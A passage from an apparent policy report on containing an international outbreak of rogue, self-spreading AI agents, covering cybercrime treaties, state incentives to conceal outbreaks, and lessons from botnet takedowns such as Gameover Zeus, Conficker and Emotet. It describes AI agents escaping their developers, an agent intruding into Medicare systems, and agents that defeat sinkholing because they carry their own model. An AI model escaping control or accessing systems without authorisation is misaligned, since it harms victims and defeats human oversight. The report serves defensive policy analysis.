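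Distrust can keep every country's effort low even when all of them could do more. If a government doubts that its rivals will clean their networks, it makes sense for it to do no more than protect itself. Barrett similarly expected countries to spend too little on preventing a bioterrorist release anywhere and more on limiting the damage at home.

A state that gains from the harm is harder to deal with, because it doesn't want the outbreak to end. It might be collecting intelligence from the agents, or protecting criminals who bring in money, as Russia has often done for people who run botnets. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, objected that Barrett stretched the idea of a public good too far, and that it works best for outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial. By that test, ending the outbreak isn't a public good for this state, and neither reassurance nor aid will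 change its mind.

Penalties might push an uncooperative country to help end an outbreak if enough other countries impose them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Once most of the world had joined, staying out cost more than it saved. The Atlantic tuna commission also imposed trade restrictions, but it had only about 35 members, so a country that ignored its rules could sell its fish elsewhere. Cutting off a safe haven for the agents would run into the same problem if a few large countries kept their links to it.

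### Why a state might report late

All of this assumes countries know where the copies are, but the state where they first appear may prefer to keep quiet. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Their secrecy broke no international reporting rule, because the health regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

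A government deciding whether to report an outbreak of agents would weigh the blame it expects if it reports against the blame it expects if others find out. If reporting brings blame worth 10 units of harm and foreign help that offsets 2, the net harm is 8. If concealment brings blame worth 15 when discovered, and the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected harm is 7.5, so the government stays silent. It would report if the help were worth 4, or if the chance of discovery were 60%. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the harm that silence does to other countries, which the government might leave out too.

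A government's silence would harm everyone else. In the model, copies that nobody removes increase by 15% a day, so 100 of them would become nearly 5,800 over a delay as long as OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare case. Deliberate delay would also be difficult to prove, because a government could say, as OpenAI did, that it was checking the facts, and be telling the truth.

Countries that didn't cause an outbreak also have reason to fear blame. The first government to find copies is likely to be one that monitors its networks well, but to outsiders it may look like the source. If it reports the copies, other countries may cut their connections to it. This measure protects them best in the model, but it also gives the government the most reason not to report.

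Public pressure can work where outsiders can see the problem. In the campaign against polio, the WHO named countries and provinces that were falling behind, a tactic known informally as "shame and blame". Pressure was possible there because paralysed children are hard to hide. In an AI agent outbreak, foreign investigators could see attacks coming out of a country, but not whether its officials had known for a day or a month. Rewarding early reports with technical help, and leaving the question of fault until the copies were under control, would probably get more governments to report. But the countries under attack would have to delay accusations just when their own voters most wanted to know whom to blame.

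## Do the cybercrime treaties cover an outbreak with no human culprit?

The cybercrime treaties cover such an outbreak only in part. They give police a quick way to save evidence abroad and a slower way to ask for the removal of agents from a foreign server. But they deal with crimes, and every crime they list requires a person who acted deliberately. If nobody meant the agents to spread, police may have no listed crime to investigate. Russia, China and India have also not joined the older of the two main treaties, and the newer one has not taken effect.

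### How the Budapest Convention works

The *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty, which took effect on 1 July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Members must criminalise a common list of acts, such as entering a computer system without permission, damaging data and seriously hindering a system's operation. This matters because many states help with a foreign investigation only if the conduct is also a crime under their own laws, a condition called dual criminality.

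The drafters used technology-neutral wording so that the offences would cover future technologies, as they explained in a report reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2023). A break-in therefore doesn't fall outside the convention merely because an AI agent chose the method.

Members must also give their own police the power to order a company to keep data for up to 90 days, to make it hand data over, and to search computers. The power to seize data includes the power to delete it or block access to it, so officers who find an agent on a server can remove it.

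Getting another country's police to use these powers requires mutual legal assistance, which can take months or years under older arrangements, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026). The convention therefore lets police ask the other country to preserve the data before they send the formal request. Each member must keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests. New Zealand's is its police force's National Crime Investigation Group, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Police have used these tools against botnets, but the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) reports that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision.

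A member may refuse to help if it considers the offence political, or if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It has to give reasons, but it decides for itself whether a ground applies. It may also postpone its answer if acting would damage its own investigation. A government that expected to be blamed for an outbreak could probably use one of these grounds to refuse or delay.

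Article 32(b), the most disputed clause, lets police read or receive data stored in another member's territory without asking that member's government, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees voluntarily. Russia never joined the convention, claiming that it violates state sovereignty by allowing cross-border operations, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The clause is narrower than that complaint suggests, since it gives police no right to break into a foreign server or delete anything there.

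In June 2026 the convention had 82 parties, including the United States, Japan, Australia and most of Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Thirteen more countries, including South Korea, Mexico and Kenya, had been invited to join. China and India did not help draft the convention, so each can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. The convention also influences countries that haven't joined, since about 85% of states have drawn on it when writing their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

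A Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, would let police send an order for a customer's details directly to a service provider in another country. It would also speed up cooperation in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had four in June 2026, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. The United States and 47 other countries had signed without ratifying, and Australia had not signed.

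### The UN convention

Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly in December 2019 to start work on a global cybercrime treaty, according to Just Security, a legal commentary site. Russia also submitted the first draft, in mid-2021. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

Russia complained in a statement to the negotiators (Russian Federation (2024)) that the text of the UN convention left out terrorist and extremist crimes. According to La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*, the convention covers attacks on computers themselves, such as hacking and spreading malicious software, and older crimes that computers make easier, such as fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Like the Budapest Convention, it provides for fast preservation of data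 and a round-the-clock contact network. Its chapter on technical assistance for developing countries could help a country that wants to clean its networks but doesn't know how.

By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, but only three of the required 40 had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Those three, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all reject the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Vietnam also declared that it would carry out the convention through cooperation agreements with other states and on the basis of reciprocity, so a country seeking its help in an outbreak might need a separate agreement.

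| | Budapest Convention | Second Additional Protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | May 2022 | October 2025 |
| States bound or ready to be bound | 82 | 4 of the 5 needed | 3 of the 40 needed |
| In force | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Party | Signed | Not signed |
| Russia and China | Outside | Outside | Signed |
| India | Outside | Outside | Signed in September 2026 |

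Critics fear that repressive governments will use the UN convention to get help against their opponents. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover not only hacking but any serious crime, which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that jails dissidents for five years could ask other countries for the dissidents' emails. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the vague definition of cybercrime and the emphasis on mutual assistance could let Moscow press Washington into helping it. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, warned that the treaty could be used for repression at home and abroad.

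Defenders of the convention can point to its safeguards. According to La Prensa, investigative measures must have oversight, clear limits and effective remedies, and countries must respect their obligations under human rights law. A state can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, as it can under the Budapest Convention. Even Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), which calls the treaty deeply flawed, credits democratic negotiators with removing problematic offences and winning a basis for guardrails.

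The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of any crime, so the UN convention's broad scope alone can't explain the alarm about it. The larger difference is that any state can join the UN convention and send requests, and existing members can't keep it out. How well the safeguards work would depend on officials turning down bad requests, and nobody can judge that until the convention is in force.

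The US did not block the consensus in 2024, but it declined to sign in Hanoi, while the UK, the EU, China and Russia signed, according to The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries*. If these positions hold, neither treaty will include both the US and China. For evidence about agents that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory, the two countries would have to rely on their bilateral assistance agreement from 2000.

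### Following one request

Suppose agents are attacking an Australian hospital from a rented server in Finland, which receives its instructions from a machine in India. (Copies reached both countries in Air and colleagues' test.) Australia and Finland belong to the Budapest Convention, but India does not.

1. Australian police open a criminal investigation. The convention's powers exist for specific investigations, so the police need a suspected offence. They don't need a suspect, and illegal access by an unknown person is enough.
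2. The Australian contact point asks its Finnish counterpart to preserve the server's data. The request must name the offence, summarise the facts, describe the data and say that a formal request will follow. Finland must act even if the conduct isn't a crime there, and must keep the data for at least 60 days. The company renting out the server can't argue that the rules apply only to telephone and internet companies, because the drafters' report counts hosting firms as service providers.
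3. If the Finnish authorities discover that a provider in another country helped to carry the traffic, they must quickly give Australia enough information to identify the provider and the route. This could lead Australia to the Indian machine.
4. Australia sends the formal request for search, seizure and disclosure, which can include deleting the agent. Finland must answer quickly if the data could easily disappear, but it follows its own law and may set conditions. It could also open its own case and delete the agent on the first day.
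5. Australia asks India for help. Neither cybercrime treaty obliges India to answer, so Australia must rely on ordinary mutual legal assistance or on goodwill.

The first three steps could take hours if the contact points work as intended. But they only save evidence, and an agent can keep running after police have copied the disk. Removal comes with the slower fourth step, unless Finland acts by itself. At the 5% daily growth assumed for the safe haven in the last section, the number of copies would grow nearly nineteenfold during the 60 days Finland must keep the data. Requests would also need to include each new server, and some servers would be in countries outside the convention. Police would probably do better to share lists of infected machines and ask every country to open its own case. The convention allows this, since members may volunteer information from their investigations.

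Australian police can take a shortcut by ordering a company that offers services in Australia to reveal who rented a server, including the customer's address and payment details, even if the company is based elsewhere. Article 32(b) would be less useful because the customer may have used a false name, leaving nobody with clear authority to consent, and an agent can't consent on a person's behalf.

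Even if India helps and the machine there belongs to a criminal, the Budapest Convention would not oblige India to extradite the suspect, because India is not a party. The convention's extradition rules cover only offences that carry a sentence of at least a year in both countries. If India were a party and refused extradition only because the suspect was Indian, it would have to put the case to its own prosecutors at Australia's request.

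The Indian machine might instead hold another copy of the agent, with no sign of anyone giving it orders. Then there is nobody to extradite, and the investigation may end there. The evidence would still be useful to engineers, but if no other treaty covers the matter, Finland can limit its use to the investigation named in the request. Australian police would then need Finland's permission to use the disk in any other investigation.

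### When nobody intended the harm

All the offences in the Budapest Convention require intention, and the drafters left its exact meaning to national law. Legally, an AI agent has no guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that this creates a "responsibility gap" because the agent isn't a legal person, the developer couldn't foresee what it would do, and the user may have asked for something lawful.

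The convention fits criminals who release agents to break into computers well, because they plainly intend the break-ins. It also covers someone who turns an open-weight model into a worm and shares it so that others can commit crimes, but not a company that publishes a general-purpose model. The sharing offence applies only to programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime and shared with the intention that people use them for it.

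If a state runs the agents, someone intends the break-ins, but the treaty gives other countries little help. Its offences cover only acts committed "without right", and its drafters wrote that it does not affect conduct under lawful government authority. The state would say that its officers had that authority, and it could refuse requests for evidence on national security grounds.

The cybercrime treaties fit worst when a model escapes from its developer. The Medicare intrusion looks like access without right, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the model to break in. Any referral to the Australian Federal Police would run into this problem.

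During the first days, the police couldn't tell an accident from an attack, so they could investigate a suspected crime and use all the fast procedures. If the evidence later pointed to an accident, their legal basis for using those procedures could weaken, even though the copies were still spreading.

National parliaments could close much of the gap without a new treaty. The convention's list is a minimum, and members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any criminal offence. If Australia made it a crime to carelessly release a dangerous agent, its police could ask Finland for evidence. Finland might insist on dual criminality (that the act also be a crime under Finnish law), but it could not object merely because Finnish law named the offence differently. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users who take commonly known risks and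 for developers who cause public harm. The failure-to-prevent offence that Australia is considering would also help, depending on the standard of carelessness it adopts.

Such laws would work best if the countries where developers are based passed them too. Those countries have the most evidence, but also the most reason to protect their companies.

### Operators who know and do nothing

A hosting company might ignore several warnings that an agent is attacking hospitals from its servers. The Budapest Convention punishes helping with a crime only if the helper intends the crime to happen, so a host that didn't care would escape liability in many countries. In others, foreseeing a result and accepting it counts as intending it, so the host might be guilty. If nobody ran the agent, the host would also have the defence that there was no crime for it to help with.

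Company liability has the same weakness. A company can be liable if poor supervision by its managers allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. That person must be human, so an AI agent doesn't count. Member countries may choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties, and Vietnam has declared that under the UN convention it will apply criminal liability to companies only as far as its own criminal code does.

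The case is stronger against a developer whose staff learn that their agent is inside someone else's computer and deliberately leave it running. The continued access then looks intentional, although a court would have to accept that failing to switch off an agent counts as accessing the computer. OpenAI's silence over Medicare is different, because the intrusion had ended weeks before the staff found it. The convention's list of offences doesn't include telling the victim late.

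This argument also fails once an agent is truly rogue, because its developer can no longer switch it off. The hosting company still can while the agent is on its servers, so a law against failing to act would be most useful if it covered hosts. Whether their governments must make them act is a separate question under general international law.

Governments are already discussing additions to the UN convention, and China has proposed a rule that comes close to covering such an outbreak. Providers of advertising, technical support and payment services could be liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using their services (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). This would reach careless companies as well as complicit ones, but it would still require criminal activity by somebody, so it wouldn't cover a host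 whose servers held agents that nobody directed. The same proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, which will put off governments that worry about censorship. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, which also assumes a human user.

Other governments want to wait. The UK would add offences only if the convention proves insufficient and other international agreements leave a real gap, and New Zealand argues that new technology alone doesn't justify new treaty obligations. The United States calls the protocol talks premature because the convention is untested, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Unintended harm seems a good candidate for the kind of gap the UK describes, and governments could raise it when they meet in January 2027 to discuss a protocol.

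Police can still get information from an operator they can't charge. During a criminal investigation, they can order a company in their own country to hand over its logs, and require anyone who understands a system to explain what the police need to know to search it. A developer could have to explain how its escaped agent works even if the developer had committed no crime. Police could enforce the order only in a country where they had opened a case, which may not be where the agents were doing the damage.

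## How have countries taken down botnets together?

Police forces have limited powers abroad, so they have often agreed on a date and each acted at home. They have done this most against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The criminals use them to send spam, steal passwords or sell ransomware gangs access to company networks. A takedown seizes, redirects or shuts off the servers and internet addresses behind a botnet. Takedowns count as joint action by the earlier test, and the most successful have cut criminals off from hundreds of thousands of machines within days, though most of the botnets have come back.

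### A takedown, step by step

The Gameover Zeus botnet stole banking passwords. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Police and companies in more than ten countries began acting against it on 30 May that year.

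The team taking down the Gameover Zeus botnet first had to map its network. Infected computers usually take orders from a control server, but Gameover's computers passed orders to each other, so there was no single server to seize. A computer that lost touch with the others tried a list of 1,000 domain names, which the malware recalculated each week. The operators needed to register only one of those names to regain contact. Researchers who had reverse-engineered the malware could calculate the same list in advance.

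The next step was to get legal authority over each part. A US federal court ordered the American registries that run endings such as .com and .org to redirect the names on the list. The court had no power over the Russian registry, which runs .ru, so it ordered American internet providers to block the names with that ending. The US government also asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, to help get them blocked at the source. The Russian registry did block them, according to *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014), a talk Garrick gave as an investigator at Britain's National Crime Agency. The court could then drop its order to the providers.

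Police and companies then acted at the same time, because operators who see one country seize their servers can move the botnet to another. Police seized servers in 11 countries while companies disrupted the peer-to-peer network by replaying its own messages. Europol, the EU's police agency, ran the operations room early in the day, and a US team that included the FBI took the late shift.

The infected computers now contacted servers set up under the court's order, a technique called sinkholing. Their requests for instructions went unanswered, but each one revealed a victim's internet address. The FBI could pass these addresses to emergency response teams in other countries, which helped owners clean their machines.

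Six weeks after the operation began, all or nearly all of the active computers were out of the criminals' reach. Cleaning them took much longer. The number of infections fell from 200,407 on 6 June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. That is about 1.2% a day, compared with 17% a day for the quarantined Mirai customers. At that rate, half the machines would still have been infected after eight weeks. The remaining infections mattered little while the machines were cut off, but the sinkhole had to stay in place. The court amended its order four times, and the order was still in force in August 2015, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015). Addis and Garrick ended their talk by asking what happens when such orders expire.

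The last step is arrests, but the main suspect in the Gameover case was not arrested. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian last known to live in the Black Sea resort of Anapa.

### Conficker, whose author nobody knew

Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows, appeared in November 2008. On the evening of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing one research institute's monitoring system. By nine the next morning, it was 115,000 an hour.

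The main response to the Conficker worm came from companies, researchers and registries, not police. The worm checked 250 new domain names a day for instructions, and the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked those names before the worm's author could use them. Police forces from several countries followed the group's mailing lists but could not or would not formally contribute, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security.

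The group needed China because some of the names ended in .cn. Members had worried about this, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. They blocked all the names, though some analysts thought the authorities had taken over names that already had owners without checking first. They also kept the data from infected computers in China on their own servers, and attempts to share data between China and the United States later caused friction. China helped with blocking but was reluctant to share data, which fits the earlier point that information is harder to share than containment work.

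Conficker's author reacted within days of the working group's public launch on 12 February 2009. A version released later that month could pass updates from machine to machine, and from 1 April it would also look for updates at addresses chosen from 50,000 domain names a day, spread across more than 100 countries' domains. ICANN and the group had less than three weeks to reach the registries. Some registries wanted a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated. In March, the group failed to block two names by mistake. In all, nearly a million computers received the new version.

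The group largely kept the author from using the network, though for a few weeks somebody used it to install fake antivirus software. But a year after the first release, five to thirteen million computers still carried the older versions. Many were in India and Brazil, where unlicensed copies of Windows were common and often weren't updated.

Investigators had not publicly identified Conficker's author when The Rendon Group finished its study. Some researchers suspected a state, on thin evidence. More than 100 registries helped block the botnet anyway, so cooperation on blocking doesn't depend on agreement about the cause. Conficker did little visible damage, though, and governments had no angry public demanding a culprit.

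### Emotet and Qakbot

In January 2021 police went further with Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers. Authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, Britain, Canada and the United States took control of its several hundred servers and shut the network down from inside, according to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Police arrested two people. On 25 April, German police used the captured servers to send infected computers a module that uninstalled Emotet.

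Taking down Emotet alone left other botnets that could rebuild it. Emotet returned in November, when one of them, TrickBot, began installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020, when companies shut down 94% of its core servers. Researchers at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the next 11 months (Ladutska, Trafimchuk et al., 2021).

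The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It gained access to the botnet's servers, identified more than 700,000 infected computers, and instructed machines in the United States and elsewhere to download an uninstaller. Police in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia also took part, and the operation seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The announcement mentioned no arrests. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the uninstaller reached tens of thousands of Windows computers, a small share of the infected machines.

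About half a million of the computers the FBI identified were outside the United States. Some were presumably in countries that had no part in the operation, so the FBI may have removed software there without asking those countries. By the earlier test, that would count as removal but not cooperation. The FBI kept the uninstaller away from owners' own files, which should make the removal easier for other governments to accept. They might object more if a foreign police force shut down an AI agent on a hospital server, where a mistake could interrupt treatment.

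### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, European and North American police have attacked such networks in repeated waves under the name Operation Endgame, which Europol and Eurojust coordinate.

| Wave | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests or warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot, DanaBot and others | About 300 | 650 | 20 warrants |
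| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | None announced |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None known |

In the first wave of Operation Endgame, police arrested four people in Ukraine and Armenia, according to Fortune (2024). A database they seized led them to customers of the SmokeLoader botnet the next year, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. The second wave targeted variants and successor groups that had appeared since the first. One of its targets, DanaBot, had resurfaced by the third wave.

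The latest wave of Endgame brought in Bulgaria, Moldova and Poland alongside more regular partners, according to Cybernews' *Europol disrupts Gootloader, two other major malware operations*. It also targeted another 102 servers belonging to StealC, a password-stealing program that police had hit only five months earlier. Endgame looks more like regular maintenance than a campaign that will finish. This is partly good news for responding to an outbreak, because the prosecutors and police in these countries already know each other and have worked together under time pressure.

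The botnet most similar to self-spreading agents is Sality, which is not in the table. On 31 August 2026, authorities from the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sinkholed this peer-to-peer botnet, which had included as many as a million machines at its peak. Europol had been supporting work against it since 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

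### How quickly the networks recovered

| Network and takedown | Time before its return | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Srizbi, late 2008 | About two weeks | Operators regained control of the infected machines |
| Gameover Zeus, May 2014 | Six weeks | At least 12,353 addresses by late July, against 200,407 infections in June |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Never fully stopped | Over 140,000 victims in 11 months |
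| Emotet, January 2021 | Ten months | About a tenth of its former size after three more months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Police target again by May 2025 | No comparable count |

The spam botnet Srizbi came back because a security firm could no longer afford to register its domain names. The Conficker group kept this in mind, and ICANN waived its fees for the Conficker domain names.

The new Gameover ran on a different network, and the coalition kept control of the old one. Dell SecureWorks (2014), a security firm that had helped with the takedown, saw the modified malware on 10 July 2014. The malware now used central servers instead of the old peer-to-peer design. The firm Arbor Networks counted 127 victims a few days into its study, 8,494 after a large spam campaign, and then 6,173, according to SC Magazine. Such counts are rough because many computers change IP address each time they connect.

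Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* found that Emotet's control servers reappeared in November 2021, but large numbers of machines began to join only in January 2022. The longest break therefore followed the takedown in which police took over the servers, uninstalled the malware and made arrests. This only suggests that those measures helped, since the gangs differed in skill and the measurements cover different things. All five networks had operators who wanted to restore them, and a takedown does not change that.

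### Suspects who stay in Russia

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so a Russian suspect is fairly safe from other countries' police at home but risks arrest when travelling abroad. In April 2017, a sealed American court order against the Kelihos botnet was already written on the assumption that its defendant, Peter Levashov, would be in Spanish custody (U.S. Department of Justice, *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, 2017). Spanish police arrested him while he was on holiday in Barcelona. Bogachev is not known to have travelled anywhere he was likely to be arrested.

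Europol links SocGholish, one of the targets of a June 2026 operation, to the Russian group Evil Corp, which it also holds responsible for earlier Zeus malware, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026).

Russia has shown that it can act against ransomware gangs when it chooses, as it did with REvil, whose 2021 victims included the meat company JBS and customers of the software firm Kaseya. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin about ransomware at their Geneva summit that June and again by phone in July, and American officials passed information to Moscow. On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected REvil members at the request of the American authorities. A US official said one of the people arrested was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline,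 which had interrupted fuel supplies on the American east coast.

Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian Security Council official said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cyber security. Defence lawyers soon said that the case had stalled because the Americans had stopped cooperating. A Russian court sentenced four of the men in October 2024 to between four and a half and six years. Four more received five years in June 2025 but went free because they had already spent about that long in custody. The convictions rested largely on stolen payment card data, not on the attacks that had prompted the American request.

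The raids on REvil are weak evidence that Russia is generally willing to help. They came while Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, and many observers saw them as a gesture meant to influence the talks then under way. Still, the men went to prison, and the FSB evidently knew where to find them. This suggests that when Russia doesn't act in other cases, it is probably more often by choice than from ignorance.

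Russia has been more willing to block domain names than to arrest suspects. Its registry blocked the Gameover names in 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea. Blocking them did not require Russia to hand over a citizen or admit fault. The United States also made cooperation easier by charging Bogachev and describing a gang based in Russia and Ukraine, without accusing the Russian state. It is unclear whether the registry would do the same today, since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine damaged relations far more than the annexation had. Russia is not on any published list of countries taking part in Operation Endgame.

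### What would carry over to AI agents

Seizing servers would work against agents that run on rented ones, because a hosting company in a cooperating country can hand over or switch off a machine whatever software is on it. Police could also freeze the funds that agents would need to pay for their own servers. In June 2026, police restricted more than €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency. These measures would do little against agents that take over other people's machines.

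Some working practices from botnet takedowns would also be useful for AI agent incidents. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collected infection data in the Gameover and Sality operations, sends network owners free reports of infected machines, so providers can learn of infections without a diplomatic request. After Conficker, ICANN set up a formal way to waive fees in an emergency and began identifying a security contact at each national registry.

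Sinkholing works because infected machines keep requesting commands from other computers, even in a peer-to-peer network such as Sality. It would be much less useful against an agent that carries its own model, like Guan and colleagues' worm, because the agent can decide what to do next without outside commands. Police also could not send it an uninstall command unless its makers had left a way to do so. Sinkholing might work if copies of an agent needed to communicate with each other. The agents that took over the German wiki posted their messages in one place, and police who seized a board like that could read their plans and perhaps find the copies.

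Millions of Conficker infections were tolerable because the machines sat idle once the author lost contact. But any surviving copy of a self-sufficient agent could restart the outbreak, so the slow cleaning that takedowns leave until last would become the main task. At Gameover's rate of 1.2% a day, cleaning would be far slower than the 15% daily growth assumed in the earlier model.

Takedowns are also slow to prepare. The partners against Sality held weekly calls in the weeks before acting, and the Conficker group was effectively founded at a meeting about eleven weeks after the worm appeared. Agents that cross borders within hours would leave no time for that. AI can speed up some of the defenders' work. Microsoft, which used a civil lawsuit to seize part of the infrastructure in June 2026, said AI had cut some analysis from hours or days to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's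 *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). But getting court orders and agreeing on a common date still take people and time.

Joint takedowns are harder when the target adapts. Conficker's author needed about two weeks to answer the group's countermeasures with a version that was much harder to block, and the group needed most of March to respond. An AI agent that can change its method on each machine would not have to wait for an author to update it, so a plan that relies on one list of addresses or one way in could be out of date before the agreed day. This is another reason for police to act country by country as they find copies. They would lose the surprise of a common date, but surprise matters less if there is no operator to warn.

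Rogue agents might be easier than botnets to remove permanently. Emotet and Gameover returned because people beyond the reach of police rebuilt them, but no gang would be waiting to rebuild an escaped agent that nobody profited from. If police removed every copy, it might stay gone, unless somebody still had the weights. If criminals or a state were behind the agents, police would again face suspects they couldn't reach.

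## What can companies do before governments act?

Companies can close accounts, shut down servers they rent out and block access to their models without anyone's permission, because they own the equipment. They can also ask a civil court to order other companies to cut off an attacker, even when the attacker is unidentified. Microsoft has used this method since 2010, often alongside police. It works best against attackers who depend on other firms' services, so it would help with some AI agent outbreaks but do little about others.

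### Suing people nobody has identified

On 22 February 2010 Microsoft obtained a federal court order in Virginia cutting off 277 internet domains used by Waledac, a spam botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers (Cranton, 2010). Microsoft had sued "John Does 1-27", a placeholder that American courts accept for unknown defendants.

Defendants normally have a right to hear about a case before a court acts against them. But notice lets the people behind a botnet move it and destroy evidence, according to slides in ICANN's *DNS Abuse*. Microsoft therefore asked for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, so the judge heard only one side. To grant such an order, the judge has to believe that waiting would cause serious harm. In a 2021 case about lookalike web addresses, a judge found that "immediate and irreparable harm" would follow without the order, according to JURIST's *Microsoft obtains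 federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021).

A company can't enforce criminal law, so it sues over harm to itself and its customers. The Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) lists typical claims, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking), misuse of Microsoft's trademarks, and trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings. Some recent suits also use RICO, a racketeering law. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, RICO let the company treat the password stealer StealC and a second program, Amadey, as one conspiracy because their separate developers relied on the same infrastructure.

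The court papers in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) show how quickly a company can get a court order. Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in Florida on 10 June 2026, and the judge signed a restraining order the next day. On 24 June Microsoft published a notice of the lawsuit, giving the five unknown defendants 21 days to answer. Overnight, Shadowserver prepared a special report to warn the owners of infected computers and national response teams, according to its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). The judge granted a longer-lasting injunction on 7 July.

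If nobody answers a lawsuit, the company that filed it can win by default. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, nobody contested Microsoft's hacking and trademark claims, and the judge accepted that Microsoft had established them. Microsoft also took possession of the Waledac domains by default in October 2010.

Google has also used this method, suing 25 unidentified people over a botnet called BadBox 2.0 under hacking and racketeering laws. A New York judge issued a restraining order on 30 May 2025 and extended it a week later (*Google LLC v. Does 1-25*, S.D.N.Y. 2025).

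### Lumma, from lawsuit to recovery

Lumma was a password-stealing program that its developer rented to other criminals. Subscriptions started at $250, and a buyer could get the source code for $20,000 and run the program without the developer. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that the company found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025.

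Microsoft sued in Atlanta on 13 May because the region had many victims, including the travel site Booking.com, which criminals had impersonated. According to court documents, at least 532 computers in Georgia were infected. The ten defendants included a developer known only as "Shamel", whom Microsoft believed to be in Russia (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court*, 2025). The court's order required the companies that ran or owned the suspect domains to give Microsoft control of them, according to *The Lumma Seizure* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

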